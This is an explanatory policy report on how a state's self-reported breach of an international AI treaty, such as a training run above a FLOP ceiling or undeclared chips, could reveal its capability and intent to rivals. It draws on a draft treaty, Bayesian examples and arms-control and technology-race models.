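# Why admitting a breach of an AI treaty can reveal a state's capability to its rivals

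## What an AI treaty would limit and what counts as an admission

An AI treaty here means an agreement between states to limit the development of artificial intelligence. The limit may apply to the computer chips a state holds, the computation used to build a system, or the use of a finished system. No such treaty is in force. Researchers have drafted some because they fear that competition between states and companies will produce AI that nobody can control, and because a state that stops alone may let another take the lead.

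Any such treaty has to deal with breaches, and a natural provision is to require states to report their own. In AI this has an unusual drawback, because a state that admits building a system above the ceiling reveals something to its rivals about its capability (what its AI systems can do, including those it has not released). It may also reveal something about its intent (whether the breach was an accident, a company's act or a deliberate attempt by the state to get ahead). Strategic loss is the harm a state suffers because rivals learn these things, apart from any penalty under the treaty.

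### Where governments stand in late 2026

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and President Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi asked only that AI remain "under human control".

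None of this limits AI development. Bessent said that the understanding would not change the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Those restrictions are limits of a sort, but one country imposes them on another, whereas a state accepts a treaty limit for itself.

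Washington has ruled out such ceilings. Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Beijing sounds more open. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a United Nations framework, and Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who wanted the UN to have a central role. Neither position commits China to a ceiling on its own chips or training. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance to follow. At the UN, governments still disagree about what makes AI dangerous, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*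 reports a recent setback even for a narrower binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

That leaves drafts, and the running example here is one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out, article by article, an agreement led by the United States and China. It aims to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The draft has no legal force and has never been tried, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. It is still useful, even to readers who don't share its aim, because its numbers, institutions and reporting duties are specific enough to reason about.

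### Why the limits fall on chips and computation

Developers make a modern AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. They usually measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Developers often train the finished model further to sharpen particular skills, which is called post-training.

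Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly. They chose to limit computation because anyone can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, when nobody can yet reliably predict what the new model will be able to do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are slightly more cautious about this substitution and consider the size of a run only sometimes a proxy for the risk.

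Computation is also easier to limit because it needs hardware that other states can count. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Outsiders can also detect the largest data centres by their size and power use. A limit on chips held outside monitored sites therefore reinforces the limit on training.

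The main thresholds in the draft are these.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule proposed by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Other training runs | Above 10²² FLOP | Report before the start; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Small training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
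| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's arithmetic, sixteen running continuously would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, so the cluster rule and the training rule fit together. The training ceiling is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and deliberately set them low.

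The limit is set low partly because the same number of operations can produce a more capable model each year. By one cited estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold annually. If that held for two years, a training run at the limit would match one that takes about nine times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and lets officials change the thresholds.

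Deployment, the use of a finished model, is harder to cap. Scher and Thiergart point out that a monitor would have to know about every running copy of the model. The draft bans the deployment of superintelligence outright but otherwise relies mainly on restricting training. Owners may keep running existing models on monitored chips, and the ban on large training runs is meant to prevent the creation of more powerful ones. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the draft would not recall them. Another treaty might well set a numerical ceiling on deployment, so "limit" covers all three here.

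### Who would receive a report

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists led by a Director-General, works under the council. It receives states' reports, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone to change a threshold for thirty days. Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the body passes everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments.

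*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same training ceilings but different institutions: a new international agency, a conference of all parties and a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This council can approve an inspection of a suspected site by majority, whereas the two-member council needs consensus, so China must consent to an inspection in China and the United States to one on its own soil.

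Much of the rest of the draft concerns verification, which Scher and Thiergart define as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification usually starts from what states report. A government lists its chips, inspectors visit and count them, and cameras show whether any leave the building. States would file reports constantly, and nearly all of them would describe lawful activity.

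### What counts as an admission

An admission is a state's own report that it has exceeded a treaty limit, made before others have proved it. For example, a government makes an admission if it learns that a company on its territory has finished a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and tells the technical body before any other party has the evidence to prove it.

A state does not admit a breach by filing routine declarations. Under the draft, each state files a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and updates it at least every 90 days. It also gives 14 days' notice before moving chips and reports permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP before they begin. But a state that corrects its register to show a large cluster outside any declared facility has made an admission, whatever the correction is called.

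Inspectors can also find the run. They are continuously present at declared facilities, and once the council approves a special inspection elsewhere, the host must open the site within 24 hours. A state that confirms what inspectors have already shown has not made an admission in the sense used here.

A state may also admit a breach after another state accuses it. Under the draft treaty, the accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The accusation may rest on good intelligence or only on suspicion. If the accused concedes the breach in its reply while the accuser still lacks proof, that counts as an admission, even though the accusation prompted it. Such late admissions will probably be common, since suspicion tends to come before proof. A whistleblower's report is never an admission, because the state has not chosen to make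 it.

The draft requires states to report their own breaches. A party that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report it to the technical body and halt it if it is still going, and the run may resume only with that body's approval. This wording suits a government that discovers a company's breach, but it fits less well when the government ordered the run, because it already knows about it.

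The draft treaty also provides no leniency, meaning a smaller penalty, for a state that reports its own breach. Under its definitions, parties must assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A later article permits parties to sabotage or destroy AI facilities, as a last resort and proportionately, on credible evidence of activities with that aim. If these provisions are read literally, an honest report of an accidental overrun would supply part of the case for an attack. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, and a negotiated text could easily treat accidents separately, but the presumption as drafted discourages states from reporting them.

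The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty in operation under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, takes nearly the opposite approach. A party that concludes it cannot fully comply despite its best efforts in good faith may write to the treaty's secretariat to explain why. The secretariat passes the letter to a committee of ten parties, which looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the meeting of all parties. That meeting can offer technical and financial help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's privileges under the treaty. In 1995 Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were among the states that warned they would miss the deadline for ending their use of certain refrigerants and related chemicals, and the committee handled the warning under this non-compliance procedure. Such a letter can embarrass a government and may affect its trade, but it does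 very little strategic harm, because learning about old refrigerators and late factory conversions gives a rival no warning of a military threat. The procedure shows that states will sometimes report their own failures when help may follow, but not that they would do so when the report describes a source of national power.

### The choice after a breach

The government whose company has finished the forbidden run can admit the breach, stay silent or deny it. Silence breaks the duty to report but requires no false statement, at least until somebody asks. Once another state makes a formal complaint, the government has five days to clarify, so it can hardly avoid either admitting or denying the breach. Denial adds a lie, which may come out later.

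How much a government would lose by admitting a breach depends on what its rivals could infer from the report and how they would respond. If that strategic loss is larger than what the state gains by admitting the breach, states will rarely report, even when they are legally required to. Whoever designs the reporting procedure therefore needs to work out when a state would still admit a breach, and whether the procedure can withhold enough from rivals to make admission worthwhile while giving the other parties enough information to act.

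## Working out what an admission tells a rival

A rival that receives a state's admission will want to know how strong that state's AI has become and whether the breach was deliberate. How much the rival can work out depends on which limit the state exceeded, how much detail the admission contains and what the rival's own intelligence services have already found.

The detail matters because some facts about computing power are much more useful to a competitor than others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider it less sensitive for an organisation to declare what computing power it owns than how it uses it, since a list of data centres does not help a competitor build anything. In their scheme, a declaration of use includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), training data and code, and anyone who obtained those could run the model.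 An admission would rarely disclose that much. A government that reports only the FLOP total of a forbidden run discloses something about use but hands over no files, so its report falls between the two in sensitivity. Baker and colleagues base their ranking on argument rather than measurement, in a working paper without formal peer review, but it seems right for the cases it covers.

### Excess chips

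Suppose a state admits that it holds 10,000 AI chips outside any declared facility. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.) If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole stock performs about 3.5 × 10²³ a day, enough to pass a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. In a year it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶.

The rival now knows the most the chips could have done since the state acquired them, but not what they did. They may have trained one very large model, served ordinary customers or sat unused in a warehouse. A cautious defence ministry will probably plan for something near the maximum. An admission about ownership can therefore alarm a rival more than a precise admission about use. This is compatible with the ranking by Baker and colleagues, which concerns what a competitor could exploit rather than what it might fear.

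The type of chip can matter as much as the number. If the rival restricts exports of advanced chips, as the United States does with China, a count of restricted chips shows it how far its controls have failed.

Revealing where chips are is a further worry. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use a declaration of data centres to choose military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that armed forces will resist telling a foreign verifier where all their chips are if they regard chips as a crucial part of their power. The two views are compatible if the first applies to chips that belong to a commercial cloud company and the second to chips that belong to a defence laboratory.

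### An oversized training run

Now suppose the limit on training is 10²⁴ FLOP and a state admits a run of 3 × 10²⁵, thirty times the limit. With the same assumption about chip speed, and 86,400 seconds in a day, the rival can calculate the hardware behind the run:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 870,000 chip-days

A total of 870,000 chip-days could mean 10,000 chips working for 87 days, 5,000 for 174 days, or 30,000 for 29 days. A rival that knows only the total can't work out how many chips were used or for how long. If the admission also includes the run's start and end dates, the rival can divide the total by the duration to get the size of the cluster. Whoever designs the reporting form should therefore treat dates as information about hardware.

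The assumed chip speed introduces some error. The H100 figures in the draft by Scher and colleagues imply roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. At that speed, the admitted run would need only about 350,000 chip-days, or 4,000 chips for 87 days. A rival that knows which chips the state uses can make a more precise estimate, but even if it doesn't know, its two estimates differ by a factor of only 2.5.

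The admission also shows that the state can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, which takes engineering skill as well as money. But it does not show that the state leads the field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than three times the size of the admitted run, and the computation behind the most demanding models had grown about fivefold a year. Whether the admitted run should worry a rival depends on how good a model it produced.

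### From operations to model strength

The rival can make a first estimate with a formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks are standard tests for AI models, and Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 of them into a single capability scale. They then related a model's score C to its training computation F:

C = k ln F + b

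Here k measures how much a developer gains by using more computation, and b measures the quality of its methods. Estimates from three families of models put k at about 0.17. Multiplying computation by thirty at constant b therefore raises C by 0.17 × ln 30, or about 0.6. That is close to the difference in C between two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and to a year's progress by the best models at the time. The three values of k range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the gain could be between about 0.4 and 0.7.

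This calculation compares the admitted model with one the same developer could have trained lawfully by the same methods. A rival would rather know how the model compares with its own, so it has to estimate b. The draft treaty's low limit already allows for yearly gains in efficiency, but researchers disagree about the size of those gains.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several measurements of how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of AI performance falls. One covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the requirement halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Another, based on the falling price of running openly available models, gives a factor of 3.2 a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety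 Report* puts the yearly factor at two to six. Ho and colleagues have a central estimate of six, with a range from one (no improvement) to fifty. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from three to sixty.

The table applies these rates to the example. It converts the admitted 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into the amount of computation that an equally capable model would have required two years earlier, assuming that the rival's best point of comparison is a set of models trained at that time.

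| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Equivalent run two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2012–2023, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (1 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 1 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP (3 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁸) |
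| *The Closing Window* | 3 to 60 times | 3 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The four measurements are not independent. The first two rows probably rest on the same 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* draws on overlapping work. Two to six times a year seems the better working range, partly because the top of Ho and colleagues' range comes from one family of models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1, and they distrust that result. But the data behind the narrower range end in 2023, before reasoning models, which Ho and colleagues regard as a notable improvement in methods, so the true rate since then may well be higher.

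It may also be wrong to use a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on the scale of training. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000 times, but for runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be as little as 20 times. Much of the measured progress came from one change, the move to the transformer architecture that today's language models use. A rate measured at one scale and in one decade may not hold for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a treaty, especially if the treaty restricts research into efficiency, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

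Even if the rival knew the average exactly, it would still have to guess how far this particular developer departed from it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Some developers of smaller models used computation up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date and computation, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of each operation than those at the 10th. The admitted run used only thirty times the limit, so a badly executed run of that size could produce a weaker model than an excellent run just inside the limit.

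Mertens and colleagues also found that computation accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of the day. This is because the frontier models in their data used about 5,000 times more computation by the end of the period than at the start, a difference large enough to outweigh differences in skill. Across all 809 models, computation explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. A FLOP total is therefore a good guide to a model's strength when it is far above anything the rival has seen, but a poor one otherwise. The run in the example used less than a third as much computation as the largest known runs, so its total leaves the model's strength uncertain.

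Training computation also doesn't account for improvements made after training. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers can improve a finished model's results by letting it use more computation on each answer. So from the admission alone, the rival can estimate the hardware to within a factor of two or three, but it could easily misjudge the model's strength by the equivalent of a tenfold change in computation.

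### A forbidden deployment

A state that admits to a forbidden deployment reveals that it has a working model and thinks the model is worth running. Admitting to a forbidden training run does not show this, because training runs sometimes produce disappointing models.

If the deployment was public, the rival has probably tried the model already and learns little from the admission. Baker and colleagues list non-public deployments that outsiders could not test in this way, including cyber attacks, disinformation and unsafe research. For these, the stated purpose may be the most valuable part of the report. A state that admits running a model above the permitted scale reveals more if it adds that the model was used to design its successor. The rival then learns that the state's researchers trust the model with difficult technical work and that a stronger one may follow.

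The rival can also estimate how much hardware the state is using from the scale of the deployment, since every running copy needs chips. It can learn little about the training run from scale alone, because the state may have trained the model lawfully before the treaty began, obtained it from someone else or exceeded the training limit as well. Unless the admission explains where the model came from, a rival will reasonably suspect a second breach. Scale is also an imperfect measure of danger, and Baker and colleagues doubt that a highly capable model has to be deployed at large scale to do harm.

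### What an admission says about intent

Besides learning about the state's capability, the rival will draw conclusions about the state's intent from its decision to come forward, because some kinds of states are more likely than others to admit a breach.

Suppose 200 states have exceeded a limit. Half are racers, which broke it deliberately to get ahead, and the other half broke it through an accident or a company's act. If 5 percent of the racers and 50 percent of the others confess, 5 admissions will come from racers and 50 from the rest. A rival that receives one of these admissions should lower its estimate of the chance that the state is a racer from 50 percent to about 9 percent (5 in 55). If a state says nothing and its breach later comes to light, the rival should raise that estimate to about 66 percent, because 95 of the 145 silent states are racers.

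No treaty has produced the data to estimate these rates, so the example only illustrates the reasoning. The two confession rates affect the answer only through their ratio. If racers confessed 1 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, the estimated chance that a confessing state is a racer would still be 9 percent. A suspicious rival that started with an estimate of 80 percent would end at 29 percent. If both groups confessed equally often, an admission would give the rival no information about intent.

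The rival may therefore come away more worried about the state's capability and less worried about its intentions. Whether it is more worried overall depends partly on how suspicious it was before. Suppose it had thought there was a 5 percent chance of a breach, and that half of all breaches are deliberate. It would have put the chance of a deliberate breach at 2.5 percent, and the admission would raise that to 9 percent. For a rival that had thought a breach 40 percent likely, the admission would lower the estimate from 20 percent to 9 percent. With these numbers, an admission raises the estimate if the rival had thought a breach less than about 18 percent likely and lowers it if the rival was more suspicious, so it is most reassuring to a rival that already suspected a breach. The reassurance is limited, because a model trained by accident still exists and the government may decide to keep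 it.

The contents of a report can also undo the good impression a state makes by sending it. A developer might pass a limit by 10 percent through a miscalculation, but it is hard to reach thirty times the limit that way. Suppose 80 percent of the racers that confess report an overrun of more than tenfold, against 10 percent of the other states that confess. Of the 55 admissions, 9 would then report such an overrun, 4 from racers and 5 from other states. A rival that reads one of these should put the chance that the sender is a racer at 4 in 9, or 44 percent, which is close to its starting estimate.

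Partial confession is a more serious difficulty. Suppose that, besides the 5 racers that confess fully, another 25 admit only a small part of what they have done, and the rival cannot tell these admissions from full ones. There are now 30 admissions from racers and 50 from the others, so the chance that an admission comes from a racer falls only to 38 percent. The rival must also treat the reported figure as a minimum, which makes it much less useful as a measure of capability. The rival then has firm evidence of some capability but little reassurance about the rest.

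Honest states have this problem too, because they cannot easily prove that they have confessed everything. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has something by producing it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show it has nothing else. They think it helps somewhat that computing power is finite. If a state's known chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations in a year and it can account for nine-tenths of them, including the admitted run, any further breach on those chips involved at most 10²⁵ operations. That bound is still ten times the limit in the example and does not cover undeclared chips, but it is much better than having no bound.

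An admission made under accusation also deserves less credit, because a racer that expects exposure within days has much less to lose by confessing. If accusation raised the confession rate to 40 percent for racers and 80 percent for the others, the chance that a confessing state is a racer would be 33 percent instead of 9 percent.

These examples group accidents with companies' acts, but a rival will want to know whether the government backed the company. Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report as evidence. A government can usually discover a breach on its own territory before an international verifier does. If it reports the company promptly, the company is probably to blame, while failure to report suggests the government was complicit. The suggestion is brief and they have not tested it. It also works better for some breaches than others. If a government reports an 87-day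 run in the second week, it appears to be doing its job as a regulator, but if it reports in the week after the run ends, it may have waited for the finished model.

### Subtracting what the rival already knew

An admission reveals only what its recipients did not already know. Suppose satellite images had shown a rival a data centre with enough power for about 10,000 chips, and other intelligence had led it to expect a training run of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. An admission that the run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would narrow that tenfold range to a single number. A state with no satellites and few spies would learn of the data centre, the run and the model from the same admission. The strategic loss from one report can therefore differ greatly between recipients.

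Harack and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a rival's intelligence services could already have found everything that a verification method might accidentally reveal, so the method would not reduce the state's security at all. With admissions, this will seldom hold completely, because confirmation still helps the rival. A rival that was 70 percent sure of a run becomes nearly certain, and it can discuss the breach openly without exposing its own sources.

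Public releases also reduce the remainder, though they can shift it from the model's capability to the developer's methods. If the state has already released the model from the admitted run, rivals can test its capability directly, so the admission adds little about that. But they now know both C and F in the formula from Ho and colleagues and can solve for b, the quality of the developer's methods. If a rival would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to build an equally good model, it learns that the other side's methods are ten times as efficient as its own. It then knows that better methods exist and are worth looking for, though not what they are.

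A state deciding whether to admit a breach has to judge what the admission would add to its rivals' knowledge without knowing what they already know. It may therefore stay silent to protect a secret that they already have.

### The transparency–security trade-off

The conflict between showing compliance and protecting secrets is familiar from older arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to limiting arms. In their formal model, state A monitors state B, which has promised not to arm. B can make itself more transparent by admitting inspectors, allowing overhead surveillance or voluntarily reporting information. Greater transparency makes A more likely to catch B cheating, but A may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman note that voluntary reports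 carry this danger too, since readers can draw unintended inferences about what the state left out.

An agreement needs enough openness for A to trust B, but not so much that A would do better by exploiting what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman express the second requirement as an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation is

1 + δW(τ) − k + δR ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

The two states share a value of 1 in each period that they keep the peace. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, is the weight they put on the next period relative to the present one, so a lasting agreement is worth 1 / (1 − δ) to them together. W(τ) is what A could expect from conflict after monitoring B at level τ. R is what B could expect after shutting out A's monitors and trying to arm, and k is the value lost in the attempt. The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the agreement. If the total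 is more than the agreement is worth, no division of the benefits can satisfy both.

For example, suppose δ = 0.9, k = 0.5 and R = 5. The agreement is then worth 10 and survives as long as W(τ) stays below about 5.6. If the information in an admission raised A's prospects in a conflict from 5.2 to 5.8, the agreement would fail even though B had admitted the breach in good faith.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have shown how little it had. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union first considered inspections of missile sites at any time and place, but both decided this would expose too much. They agreed on the Intermediate-Range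 Nuclear Forces Treaty after limiting access and devising a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of permitted ones. The cases show that governments take the trade-off seriously, though they all concern weapons and inspections rather than AI or admissions.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets lie near the thing under inspection and how much outsiders already know. For AI, Harack and colleagues similarly ask how sensitive the information is, whether the method reveals anything beyond compliance, and what the other side could discover unaided. By these criteria, the trade-off would be fairly mild for a breach at a commercial data centre in a country with a free press, and much more severe for the same breach in a military laboratory in a closed state.

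A state that admits a breach in a written report can leave out secrets unrelated to the treaty that an inspector walking through the building would see. But because the state controls what the report says, the report is less credible than an inspection. The other parties will probably ask for an inspection to confirm it, and then the state has the disadvantages of both.

More importantly, the two kinds of state are trying to protect different things. A compliant state worries that an inspection will reveal more than its compliance. Harack and colleagues observe that if a method could confirm compliance and reveal nothing else, there might be no trade-off left. Privacy-preserving verification aims to do this by having a technical system check the data and pass on only the result. But for a state in breach, the result itself is the secret, because a rival that reads only the word "exceeded"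 learns that a forbidden run has taken place. Careful design can remove the location, dates and exact size from an admission, but a report that left out the breach would no longer be an admission.

An admission may also reveal either strength or weakness. Inspections worried Britain because they would have exposed weakness, whereas an admission usually reveals strength. Coe and Vaynman note that a newly armed state has good reason to show its power, since others will then offer it better terms. They also cite research showing that a state may hide its strength, even at the risk of war, because an opponent who knew of it would take effective countermeasures. An admission of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could reveal strength or weakness, depending on what the rival expected. A rival that expected no forbidden run would see evidence of a new competitor, while one that had feared a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would learn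 that the other side is much further behind than it had supposed.

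## Judging how a rival will respond

A rival that learns of a breach can race harder by spending more or cutting back on safety work. It can leave the treaty, which lets it race openly, or try to stop the other state's programme by sabotage or attack. It can concede the lead because it concludes that it is too far behind to compete, or it can stay calm, perhaps because the breach was small or the explanation convincing. It may also combine responses, for example by offering talks while preparing a cyberattack.

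No state has yet admitted a breach of an AI treaty, so nobody can count how often rivals respond in each way. The evidence consists of formal models, one experiment with paid volunteers and a handful of Cold War cases.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states competing in AI already face the threat of sabotage. A state that built and controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals have a motive to stop the project in either case. They could use methods ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. This is a strategic argument rather than a finding,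 and its main precedent is weak, because the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack.

An admission could make such a stand-off either safer or more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list transparency into data centres among the measures that would keep it stable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think it stays stable only if states can see a good deal of each other's projects and are able to sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. An admission lets the rival see more. The rival has less reason to strike on a guess if it learns that the admitted run is far from a decisive capability, but if the run is close to the level it fears, it learns that it has little time left to act.

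The timing matters because of a result about nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that is working on a bomb and an observer that sees its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer watches the programme and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. Bas and Coe show in an appendix that the danger of war ends once the weapon exists, because the observer then offers terms that the new nuclear power will accept. They also find that the historical record fits the model, since a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most dealings between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker.

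For AI, this suggests that an admission in the last weeks of a forbidden training run is more likely to provoke an attack than one in the first week. The draft treaty's requirement to halt a run once it is discovered would help, since a halted run is no longer about to finish. The comparison is weaker for a run that has finished. A new bomb deters attack almost at once, but a new model may take months to yield any military advantage, and the state must run it in data centres that a rival can still attack. The dangerous period could therefore continue well after training ends.

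Bas and Coe also find that uncertainty about a nuclear programme's progress can produce "mistaken" preventive wars. An accurate admission could prevent one if the rival had overestimated the other state's progress. But in the same model, better monitoring may encourage states to seek the bomb.

The rival may prefer to bargain. In a later paper on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects the generous offer will refuse the early one and continue its programme. If AI programmes resemble nuclear ones in this respect, a rival that rewards late admissions too well gives other states a reason to continue their programmes for longer before admitting to them.

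### A model of racing

Racing harder is the response that theorists have studied most closely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a research capability x, which stands for the resources it brings to the race. Chance sets x anywhere between zero and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. (This is broader than capability as used elsewhere here.)

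Each state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance in the race is x − s. If state 1 wins, it puts the technology to use. With probability s₁ this goes well, and otherwise a disaster harms both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. State 1 therefore expects

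s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the two states' chances of winning. These depend on the lead in performance:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20. The weaker state can easily win by luck when m is low, but the state with the better performance almost always wins when m is very high.

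Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model under three information conditions. With no information, neither state knows even its own research capability, so both choose the same level of safety. With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Strong states choose more safety because they are likely to win anyway, and weak states choose less. With public information, each state knows both capabilities, and its choice depends on the gap between them.

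The clearest results come from public information in the limit where m grows without bound. The laggard will cut its safety as long as winning is worth more to it than losing. Winning is worth s(laggard), and losing to the leader is worth (1 − η) × s(leader), so it stops when the two are equal. The leader needs to match the laggard's performance, so it can choose more safety than the laggard only by the size of the gap:

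s(leader) = gap + (1 − η) × s(leader)

Solving this gives the leader a safety level of the gap divided by η, or 1 if the gap is larger than η. The leader wins, so the chance of disaster is one minus its safety level.

| Enmity | Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
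| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 82% |

In the model, narrowing the capability gap between bitter enemies from 0.45 to 0.09 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 percent. Friendlier relations lower that chance considerably when the gap is wide but very little when it is narrow. If the model is roughly right, an admission is most dangerous when it reveals that the two states are nearly equal in capability.

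### When knowing the gap makes a race safer

Real races are less decisive than this. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the average chance of disaster across all possible pairs of states, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer below that.

When states know each other's capability, the danger comes from those that know they are close. When information is private and each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states that cut corners because they cannot tell that their rival is weak too. As decisiveness falls, two states that know they are close quickly restore their safety, since giving up a little safety no longer adds much to their chance of winning. States that don't know the gap adjust more slowly. Having no information at all is never riskier than having private information,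 though hardly any government knows so little about its own programme.

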